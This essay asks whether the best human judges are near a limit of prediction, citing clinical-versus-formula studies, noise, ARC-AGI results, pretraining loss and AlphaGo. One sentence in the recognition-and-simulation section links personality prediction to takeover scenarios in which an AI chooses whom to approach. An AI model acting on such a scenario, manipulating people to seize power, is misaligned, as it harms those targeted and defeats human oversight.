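*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies comparing experts with formulas at predicting human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. By the count most favourable to the formulas, they were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, about as accurate as the experts in 65, and less accurate in eight. In those eight, the experts generally had more information than the formula. The experts' training and experience made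 no measurable difference to the result, and neither did giving them more data. The formulas' lead was larger when the experts had interviewed the person. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) examined 67 studies of mental health practitioners and also found the formulas more accurate, but only somewhat.

The formulas were crude, and most just multiplied a handful of facts by fixed weights and added the results. An expert who loses to one is certainly below the limit. We learn less from ties, because an expert and a formula might tie either because both are close to the limit or because both miss the same pattern.

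Reviews of this research find that people are good at noticing which facts matter but poor at combining them into a judgement. This is a problem for the ceiling hypothesis, which holds that people get the most out of the limited evidence they have.

One could fairly object that these were ordinary professionals, while Smith was writing about the most thoughtful people alive. An average over many clinicians could hide a few who beat every formula, though they would probably not be the most experienced ones, since experience made no difference.

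### Why disagreement is error

Suppose two doctors read the same file. One puts the chance of cancer at 30% and the other at 70%. They cannot both be making the best use of the file, and we can conclude this without ever learning whether the patient has cancer. For any *n* judges with guesses *g<sub>i</sub>*, whose average is *ḡ*, and any truth *θ*,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i-\theta)^2=(\bar g-\theta)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2$$

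The left side is the judges' average squared error. The last term depends only on how much they disagree, and it would be zero if they all gave the average answer. The two doctors' Brier scores average 0.29 whether or not the patient has cancer. If both had said 50%, each would have scored 0.25, so they could have reduced their average error by 0.04 without any new information.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted disagreement of this kind "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. They describe an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55%, as when one quotes $9,500 and another $16,700. They also discuss a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. The average sentence was 7 years and the standard deviation between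 judges was 3.4 years, so even if the average sentence for each case was exactly right, a typical judge missed it by about three years.

Experts may disagree with each other partly because they have different experience, and each might be right given what they know. But this cannot explain why experts disagree with themselves. When software developers estimated the same job on two different days, their estimates differed by 71% on average. When pathologists rated the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their ratings was only 0.61, which is usually interpreted to mean that about 39% of the variation came from the occasion rather than the tissue.

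Formulas have no noise because they always give the same answer to the same facts. This accounts for much of their success and helps explain why a formula fitted to a judge's own past decisions can beat the judge.

Noise is strong evidence that individual professionals fall short of the limit, but weaker evidence that AI could beat people in general. A dozen experts who judge independently and average their answers will remove most of the noise. They will still make the errors they share, which don't show up as disagreement. So the ceiling hypothesis looks false for individual professionals, but a well-run panel could still be near the limit.

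### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while the psychologist Gary Klein had spent his studying firefighters and others whose snap decisions were often excellent. In 2009 they published a joint paper on why they disagreed. As Sotala recounts, they agreed that expert intuition is trustworthy under two conditions. The environment must have stable links between the cues an expert can see and what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

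By their account, medicine and firefighting are fairly regular, unlike the future price of a single stock or the distant political future. An earlier classification by James Shanteau fits these conditions. It lists weather forecasters, livestock judges, accountants and chess masters among the experts who perform well, and psychiatrists, parole officers, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers among those who perform badly. Many of the studies in which clinicians did poorly came from fields in the second group, so they may understate how good human judgement becomes where people can learn.

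Even under favourable conditions, people do not reach the limit. Chess masters get clear feedback from every game, but a free program beats all of them.

High-stakes strategy, such as planning a war or managing a nuclear crisis, meets the conditions only in part. Kahneman and Klein thought warfare, like poker, was regular enough for skill to improve the odds, although any single outcome is uncertain. But strategists get much less feedback than poker players. A professional poker player sees the results of thousands of hands a year, while a president may face one nuclear crisis in a lifetime, and historians will still be arguing decades later about why it ended as it did. We should therefore expect even the best strategists to have poorly trained intuition.

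The implications for AI depend on why the strategists struggle. If world politics has few regularities, nobody can do much better than they do. The ceiling hypothesis is then right, but the ceiling is low enough that an attentive newspaper reader is near it too. If the regularities exist but people have had too few chances to learn them, there may be a lot of room to improve on the best strategist.

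The political scientist Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better at long-range forecasts than educated newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein took this to mean that the task was impossible. They asked how anyone could know what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. But Sotala points out that a subject can become more predictable as the people studying it improve. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a theory of the atmosphere, so the failures of early forecasters did not show that accurate forecasts were impossible.

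Both may be right over different periods. People can forecast political events reasonably well up to about a year ahead, but their accuracy falls towards chance at three to five years. A strategist who revises the plan every month mostly needs the shorter forecasts, and a better judge could make those somewhat more accurate.

An AI system would have no more nuclear crises to learn from than people do. But it could practise on smaller, related problems such as bargaining, bluffing and persuasion, which happen millions of times a day and leave records. Sotala suggests that a system could check its predictions of human behaviour against forums, mailing lists and videos without interacting with anyone. It is an open question whether skill at bargaining carries over to a standoff between governments, in either people or machines.

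### Recognition and simulation

Sotala argues that we should expect AI to improve on human judgement. He starts by dividing expertise into recognising patterns and running mental simulations, drawing on Klein's work.

Sotala's example of recognition is a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was too hot for such a small fire, and it was oddly quiet. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Moments later, the floor collapsed into a burning basement he had not known was there. He attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. Sotala's explanation is that the lieutenant had automatically compared the scene with the many kitchen fires he remembered and noticed that it did not fit.

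When nothing familiar comes to mind, experts imagine how events might unfold. Klein found that these mental simulations rarely involve more than about three causes and six steps, perhaps because working memory can hold no more. Even so, one professor using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange largely predicted how the Polish economy would respond to the end of socialism. He did not foresee that the government would be more cautious about closing unproductive factories than it had promised.

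A computer could run a simulation with thousands of causes, investigate many sub-questions at once and correct the model when it fails. Sotala does not think the simulation would have to be enormous to be useful, because the best human forecasters see much further ahead than others and don't seem to consider vastly more factors. On recognition, he cites a study in which software judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did. This result is directly relevant to takeover scenarios in which an AI system has to know whom to approach.

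The argument is stronger for recognition than for simulation. A computer can simulate weather with millions of numbers because physicists know how each parcel of air pushes on the next, but nobody has equations for how a Polish minister reacts to a strike. Each cause added to a political simulation brings another relationship to estimate, and Lake and colleagues note that more complicated models generally need more data, so where data are sparse, a model with three causes may predict better than one with three thousand.

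Sotala's 2016 draft concluded that the limits of prediction did not seem to put much of an upper bound on AI. The summary of his revised paper is more cautious. It omits that claim and keeps only his expectation of substantial improvement, which is about as much as the evidence on expertise can support.

### Arguments from evolution and from human differences

People often use two arguments to try to settle this question without measuring anyone's judgement. The first, which Smith also used, is that natural selection has left little to improve. It is most plausible for tasks that our ancestors faced every day and suffered badly for getting wrong, such as judging a distance or reading an angry face.

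*We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* offers some support, because the machines' lead seems to shrink as a task gets closer to what brains do well. A cheap phone can multiply more pairs of thousand-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. Chess, which relies partly on recognising patterns, was much harder to automate. IBM needed 480 custom chips to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and won only two games to one, with three draws. Even today's far stronger programs cannot do a grandmaster's life's work in a second. The lead might be smaller still in judgement, but the essay rejects that conclusion. It finds no evidence that people are near any limit in running a research programme or finding the principle behind a set of data, neither of which evolution selected for.

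Human brains also evolved under constraints unrelated to good judgement. Sotala notes that a baby's head must fit through the birth canal, the brain uses a great deal of energy, nerve signals are slow and somewhat unreliable, and wiring takes up a growing share of the space as brains get larger. It would be a coincidence if better thinking stopped being useful at exactly the brain size where childbirth became dangerous. Someone who thinks the best human judges are near the limit could answer that a small brain may be enough. If three restaurant reviews support only one sensible estimate, a larger brain will not find a better one. That is true of simple problems, but it doesn't tell us how many important problems are simple.

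The timing of civilisation suggests that human intelligence is nowhere near a peak. When DragonGod asked on the forum LessWrong whether AI could ever surpass humans as completely as humans surpass chimpanzees, one commenter replied that people built civilisations almost as soon, in evolutionary terms, as they became clever enough. Slightly less clever creatures had failed to do so for millions of years. We may therefore be close to the least intelligent species that could have managed it, much as the first animals to crawl ashore were probably bad at walking. This is a good argument about intelligence in general, but a weaker one about judgement. Our ancestors were judging allies and rivals long before anyone built a city, so evolution may have refined that ability more than our ability to do algebra.

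The second argument is that if more ability keeps producing better results all the way up the human range, it would presumably keep doing so beyond that range. Sotala cites a study that has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people for decades. Differences in ability mattered even within the top 1%. In the lowest quarter of that group, 0.4% got tenure at a leading American university, compared with 3% in the highest quarter. The share with patents rose from 3.8% to 7.5%, and reached 19% in a group selected as the top one in 10,000.

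These figures show no plateau in achievement, but they are little evidence about a limit on judgement. The young people were selected for mathematical and verbal reasoning, and the ceiling hypothesis allows for AI far surpassing us in mathematics. People also compete for tenure and patents, so a small advantage can decide who gets them, just as a sprinter who is one hundredth of a second faster wins the gold medal even if all the finalists are close to the fastest a human body can run.

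A plateau among the best human judges would not be strong evidence that they are near the limit either. The best chess programs are rated several hundred points above the best human players, even though the top ten humans usually have ratings within about 100 points of one another.

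## Do present AI systems learn from few examples as well as people do?

Sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs, can refer to three different abilities in an AI system:

- **Training:** how much text developers need to produce the model in the first place.
- **Learning from the prompt:** how quickly a finished model catches on when a user includes a few examples with a request.
- **Learning on the job:** how much the model improves over weeks of work, as a new employee does.

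After training, a model's weights usually stay fixed, so anything the model learns from a user or a job has to fit in the prompt or in notes it keeps.

The ceiling hypothesis is mainly about how well a judge can assess a new case, so a model that needed far more examples than a person does to learn could still judge well after training.

### A child's words and a model's

The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child is exposed to two to seven million words a year, or at most about 84 million by the age of 12. By 2025 developers were training leading models on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) refers to hundreds of trillions. At seven million words a year, a child would need about a million years to hear even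 ten trillion tokens.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. The model learns much more from its larger body of text than a 12-year-old, who cannot write legal briefs in Finnish or explain organic chemistry. Developers also use more text than they need to. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers train them for longer than would be best if training were the only cost. Patel and Han report that leading models are trained on up to 100 times as much text for their size as the most efficient training would use. At that extreme, developers could use the same computation to train a model ten times larger on a tenth of the text. That would still leave a gap of about ten thousand to one.

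Some researchers object that children learn from far more than words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes have taken in about 50 times as much data as there is in the text used to train the largest language models. But much of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next, and children born blind still learn to speak and reason well.

Others count evolution as a kind of training that every child inherits. The human genome holds only a few billion bits, while ten trillion tokens of text take up tens of thousands of times more, so evolution cannot have passed on anything like that much information. It could have passed on a very good way of learning, which takes far less space to describe. That would make people efficient learners from birth, but a better way of learning might still exist.

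### Puzzles with a few examples

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well people and machines learn from a handful of examples. ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, before and after a change such as filling every enclosed shape with yellow. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University gave these puzzles to 1,729 people, with three attempts at each. They reported in 2024 that the average person solved 76% of an easier set and 64% of a harder one, both well below the 85% that people often quote. At least one person solved 790 of the 800 puzzles.

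The best program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles, and GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, solved none. OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% in December 2024, at an estimated cost of $4,500 per puzzle. A year later the company's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% for less than $12 per puzzle. The puzzles still had the same number of examples, so the systems had become much more efficient with computation but hardly more efficient with data.

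ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, which may interact or depend on context. Its designers tested about 400 people in person and kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved within two attempts. The average participant solved about 60%. At launch, ordinary language models scored 0% and the best reasoning models scored a few percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual contest, where systems must run offline, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

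Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one such system, a top entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several agents each write and test small programs to transform the grids, while another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

Frieder's agents run on a large language model, so they start each puzzle with a vast amount of prior training. Systems without that training do much worse. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. People have a lifetime of experience too, so neither comparison isolates the skill of learning from three grids. But the gap between 36% and 91% suggests that much of the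 agents' success depends on what the language model learned beforehand.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests something closer to learning on the job. It consists of turn-based games with no instructions and no stated goal, so the player has to experiment to work out the rules and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The score depends partly on how many actions a system needs compared with people. The designers set the difficulty by testing the games on people, who can solve every one. At launch, the leading AI models scored less than 1%.

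Some of that failure came from forgetting. A model's harness, the software around it, determines which tools it can use and what it retains from one move to the next. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, a model keeps only the notes it selects. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI's engineers let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

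The next model did far better in either harness. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives its September 2026 results with the standard harness and with a "provider adapter" that preserves the model's reasoning. Faisal gives the December results for the other three models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
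| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none.

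Frieder's entry learned each game without any training on it. The agent tried a few actions at a time and wrote down the rules it had confirmed, the guesses it had ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. This resembles learning on the job, but a game is much shorter than a job, and over two years in an office an employee picks up many things that nobody would think to write down.

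### A basic gap, or a shrinking one?

In 2025 the software engineer Steve Newman suggested that poor sample efficiency might be a basic gap between AI and people. He noted that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars had logged millions. A released model never learns anything new, so it always works like an employee in the first hour on the job. Newman also worried about how developers would train models to manage long projects, because if the only feedback is whether each attempt succeeded, a month-long project provides just one bit of information.

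Newman suspected that examples in a prompt only trigger ideas the model learned in training. He argued that if models learned quickly from such examples, as he had often heard, they should be able to solve ARC puzzles, which at the time they mostly could not.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that AI's deficits are a matter of degree and are shrinking. Results since then support his view. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from a few percent to more than 90% in 21 months, and the same rise on ARC-AGI-3 took less than nine. If models had lacked some essential ingredient, their scores should have levelled off well below people's.

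Newman's suspicion about reminders is harder to dismiss. Some developers train their systems on huge numbers of artificial puzzles, and after enough practice, each new puzzle may combine rules the system already knows. This explanation works less well for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra described the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. The model may already have known every rule, but it still had to work out from a few moves which ones applied, much as people do when they solve new problems.

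Newman's point about long jobs has held up best, because none of these tests lasts for months. Good judgement about people or institutions often comes from experience gained over such long periods.

### Is training becoming more efficient?

In November 2026, OpenAI published evidence about how fast models learn in training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argues that the best way to follow progress in AI is to measure how well models predict text, and he includes OpenAI's own measurements on code that it had kept out of training.

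The measure is called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and note the probability *p* it assigns to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a long text, take the natural logarithm of each probability, average them and reverse the sign:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

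A lower loss is better, and a model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would score zero. No model could reach zero on real code, because programmers make choices that nothing earlier in the file determines. The loss from those choices is irreducible error, and nobody knows how large it is.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores correspond to the models giving the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

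Most of the improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis of OpenAI's figures, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast.

This shows that OpenAI's models are getting better at prediction faster than before, but not that they learn more from each word. The loss could have fallen just because OpenAI used more computers, more text or a larger share of code in training. OpenAI plotted the loss against the date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against the computation used in training. A plot against the amount of text would be even more useful for judging how much the models learn from their data.

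The acceleration may also be a one-time recovery. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training. On this account, once OpenAI solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once and use the computing power that had built up in the meantime. The timing fits, but gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact.

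Some writers also doubt the measure. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) also points out that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. The set of test code was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden bend in the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

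Patel and Han came closer to separating the possible causes. They trained small models using different combinations of published recipes for building a model and public collections of text, both dating from 2019 to 2025. Better recipes cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 3.7, while better text cut it by a factor of 12.

The 2019 training text was about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 the collections drew on the whole internet, and researchers used trained filters to select the pages that would help a model most. So the larger gain came from choosing better text. The improvement in the learner itself works out at about 24% a year. That figure measures savings in computation, so it doesn't show that models need less text to learn.

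These models were small and the tests fairly easy, and Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models. They also cite Greenblatt's observation that AI researchers could find many such improvements by trial and error, which might speed up progress a good deal. But improving a model by choosing its training data well does not make it better at learning from a few examples.

### Full marks

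A human lead on these tests would not establish Chollet's claim that people are near the optimum, and machines catching up does not refute the ceiling hypothesis. ARC-AGI-3 includes only games that people can solve, so a machine with a perfect score might be level with the best people or far ahead of them. The number of actions used is slightly more informative. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, but the hypothesis is about the best humans, who are much harder to beat than the median tester.

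For each game, one could in principle calculate how many actions an ideal player would need on average, starting without the rules. If the best human players are within an action or two of that number, a machine can beat them only narrowly, however intelligent it is. If they need three times as many, a machine could beat them by a wide margin.

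## Can a machine gain better intuition than the people it learned from?

A language model starts by imitating people. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023), the economist Tom Cunningham identified five ways in which an imitator's judgement could still be better than theirs. It can average out people's errors, answer each question as the relevant specialist would, combine facts that no single person knows, start from better assumptions, or make deliberate use of knowledge that people have but can't put into words.

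Cunningham also separated several meanings of "better than people". An AI might have a smaller error than the typical person, the average of everyone's answers, or the best single person, which is the standard in the ceiling hypothesis. The strictest standard compares the AI on each question with whoever came closest to the truth. That is too strict for uncertain questions, because in a large enough crowd somebody always guesses right by luck.

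### Copying people without their mistakes

Suppose *n* builders estimate the cost of the same job. Each estimate equals the true cost plus a bias *b* that all the builders share and an independent error with variance *σ*². The expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose the builders all forget the permit fees, which makes their estimates $10,000 too low, and their independent errors have a standard deviation of $20,000. One builder will typically miss by about $22,400, the average of 25 builders by about $10,800, and the average of a million still by about $10,000. Averaging *n* estimates divides the independent part of the squared error by *n* but doesn't reduce the shared bias, so an AI system that learned only from builders' estimates would leave out the fees too.

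Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, showed that imitating even one judge can remove some error. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used personality-test scores to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 test scores to predict that psychologist's ratings. He fitted these formulas without using the patients' actual diagnoses, yet 25 of the 29 agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. The formulas kept each psychologist's usual way of weighing the scores and left out the effects of boredom and tiredness.

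| Who or what rated the patients | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical formula imitating a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Best psychologist | 0.39 |
| Best formula imitating a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Simple formula based on diagnoses | 0.44 |

The average of all 29 psychologists was still worse than the best one. One of the formulas that imitated them beat the best psychologist, but nobody could have known which formula to choose without checking the diagnoses.

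The formulas' accuracy may also come less from the psychologists' judgement than it seems. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that even formulas with random weights beat human judges, as long as each fact counted in the right direction. The gains from imitation are also modest. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found that such formulas beat the people they imitated on 42 of 52 tasks and raised the correlation by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices and only 0.03 for experts, though Kaufmann and Wittmann did not consider this difference firmly established.

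Chess shows a similar pattern. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, who are weak amateurs, and another from players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of around 1500.

They surpassed their teachers because of a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model chooses something other than its most probable option. If the model gives move *i* a probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, then at temperature *τ* it plays that move with probability proportional to *p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>1/*τ*</sup>. At a temperature of 1 it plays each move as often as people do, blunders included, and Zhang and colleagues proved that such a perfect copy cannot beat its best teacher. At a temperature of 0.1, a 60–40 split between two moves becomes 98–2.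 The model then nearly always plays as the majority would, which helps if most players find the good move and the rest blunder in different ways. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions where a blunder would have done serious damage.

But a third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think the better players' moves were too alike for a majority vote to help. They also stress that their result shows only that a model can remove errors, not that it can find solutions beyond a human expert. So imitating people without their errors could bring an AI system up to the level of a good panel, but probably not far beyond the most thoughtful people.

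### Knowledge that no single person has

An imitator can also combine what different people know. Cunningham gives an algebraic example, which can be adapted to house prices. Suppose one estate agent has sold a house with a garden and a sea view for $500,000, and a similar house with the view but no garden for $450,000. Another agent has sold a similar house with both for $500,000, and one with the garden but no view for $420,000. The first agent knows that a garden adds $50,000 and the second that a view adds $80,000, but neither knows both. If the two amounts simply add up, a computer with both agents' records can work out that a similar house with no garden or view is worth $370,000.

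Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this with a world of fictional people and places. They simulated experts who each knew part of that world, and trained small language models on what the experts wrote. When each expert was right about only 20% of the facts but the errors were random, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. When each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, a model could still score almost perfectly if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

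The hardest questions required combining two facts when no single expert knew both, such as where a certain company's founder was born. The model answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for guessing based on which names often appeared together. It got more than 60% right when it could write out the intermediate step. The models were small by current standards, so the figures matter less than the conclusion that a model trained by imitation can give correct answers that none of the experts it imitates could have given.

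The condition that experts write mostly about what they know also matters outside the laboratory. Cunningham points out that people who write about hydrology usually know some hydrology, but those who write most about a conspiracy theory are often the least reliable. A model that learns to imitate whoever writes most about a topic may therefore have poor judgement on the political questions where good judgement is scarce.

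Some knowledge is never written down. Smith's example on Noahpinion is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chipmaking machines that are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Nobody at Zeiss knows the whole method, because countless small tricks are spread among the employees. Smith suggests that AI could assemble such knowledge from cameras and sensors on a factory floor, then improve the process through many small experiments, though he gives no example of this having happened.

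### More cases and more variables

If a doctor has seen 20 patients with a rare disease and six had a certain symptom, the doctor can estimate that the symptom occurs in 30% of cases, give or take about 10 percentage points. With 20,000 cases, the margin would be about 0.3 points. The extra precision hardly matters for a single common symptom, but it does for rare combinations of symptoms. If one patient in 10,000 has a particular combination, a doctor who sees 20,000 patients in a career will see about two of them. A system trained on 20 million records would have about 2,000 to learn from, which would give it a much better basis for judging the next such patient.

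It is less clear whether a system could learn a better prior from human writing alone. Cunningham imagines a language model trained on records of where astronomers saw Venus, before any astronomer had noticed the planet's cycle. If someone asks the model where Venus will be in June, it will give the same wrong answer an astronomer would. But it might give the right position if it is asked to complete the record of a June observation. In 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear example of this. The thought experiment still suggests that a chatbot trained to answer like a sensible person could sometimes have learned better judgement than its answers show.

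Computers can also weigh more facts at once than human working memory allows, though this does not always help. Later research did not support many psychologists' belief that diagnosing patients from the test in Goldberg's study required recognizing complicated patterns among the scores. The best possible weighted sum of the scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the diagnoses, and a formula that added three scores and subtracted two others came within 0.02 of that. A machine's ability to combine hundreds of variables helps only if the answer depends on combinations that a simple sum leaves out.

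### Practice in Go and chess

Go players long thought their game required human intuition. The board has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, too many for any computer to search exhaustively, and strong players often choose a move because it feels right. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself.

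AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of the second game, looked like a mistake to the commentators. AlphaGo estimated that only one human player in 10,000 would have chosen it (IT Brew, 2025). In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. Hassabis leads DeepMind, so he is not a neutral judge, but the move shows that a system that began by copying people can be right when it departs from what they would do.

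However, a single brilliant move is weak evidence of better intuition. Google DeepMind also gives odds of one in 10,000 for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him win. AlphaGo chose its moves by looking ahead as well as by recognising patterns.

DeepMind's next version lets us separate the two abilities. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and used no human games. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and a value *v*, between −1 and 1, for how likely the current player is to win. This is close to a Go player's intuition, since the network recognises good positions from experience and gives no reasons.

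During practice, the program examined about 1,600 possible continuations before each move, using the network to decide which ones deserved attention. This search usually found better moves than the network had first suggested. After each game, the program adjusted the network to reduce

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\ln p_a+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here *z* is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the first term penalises bad predictions of who will win, much as a Brier score does. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities *p* match the search's probabilities *π*. The last term keeps the numbers inside the network from growing too large. The improved network then guided a better search, which gave it better moves to learn from. A person might improve in the same way by analysing every position for an hour until the right move became obvious at a glance.

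After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. A larger version practised for 40 days. Silver and colleagues then measured how well it played with and without search, on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, without search | 3,055 |
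| AlphaGo version that beat the European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The network alone would win only about one game in 50 against the program that beat Lee, so much of the superhuman strength came from looking ahead. But human professionals look ahead too, and even without doing so the network was nearly as good as a program that had beaten a professional who could. Its intuition was therefore probably better than any human player's, although nobody seems to have tested this by making champions play without looking ahead.

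Silver and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical network to imitate strong human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day of training.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to other games in a program called AlphaZero. Later chess networks make it easier to judge intuition on its own. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes one that imitates the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess program, and plays without search. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in blitz games on Lichess, where each player has only a few minutes and must rely heavily on intuition. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that the same network rated only 2299 in a tournament against other programs, and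 argues that the evidence supports calling such networks "master" strength but not "grandmaster".

Learned judgement has also kept improving in chess programs that search. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that giving the program Leela Chess Zero a better network helped it finish ahead of Stockfish and other leading programs in several elite tournaments.

People can learn some of what these programs have learned. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for chess ideas that did not appear in human games. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four then found the move AlphaZero chose in new positions more often than before. Four players are too few to say how large the effect is, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. But if the effect is real, even some of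 the world's best players had not reached the limit of human chess intuition, let alone of chess intuition in general.

### What diplomacy lacks

The main objection to generalising from these results is that Go offers unlimited practice and a clear score. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games, which would take a person playing ten a day about 1,300 years, so it did not learn more from each game than people do. Go also has fixed rules, so a program can work out exactly what position each move will lead to. Diplomats get little practice and unclear feedback, and they have no rulebook for what the other side can do next.

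Some people who work on AI turn this into a general argument, often called the human data bottleneck. They say today's models can come to know everything people know, because they learn from human writing and human ratings. But to discover something people don't know, a system must try new things and see whether they work in practice.

The argument is right about AlphaGo Zero, but human data contain more than it assumes. Nobody has read more than a tiny fraction of them, so they probably hold many connections that nobody has noticed, like the value of the house without a garden or a view. Much human writing also records what happened, not just what people thought about it. A hospital file contains the doctor's opinion and, later, whether the patient recovered. A system that learns to predict the recovery is learning from the outcome itself, so it could become more accurate than the doctor.

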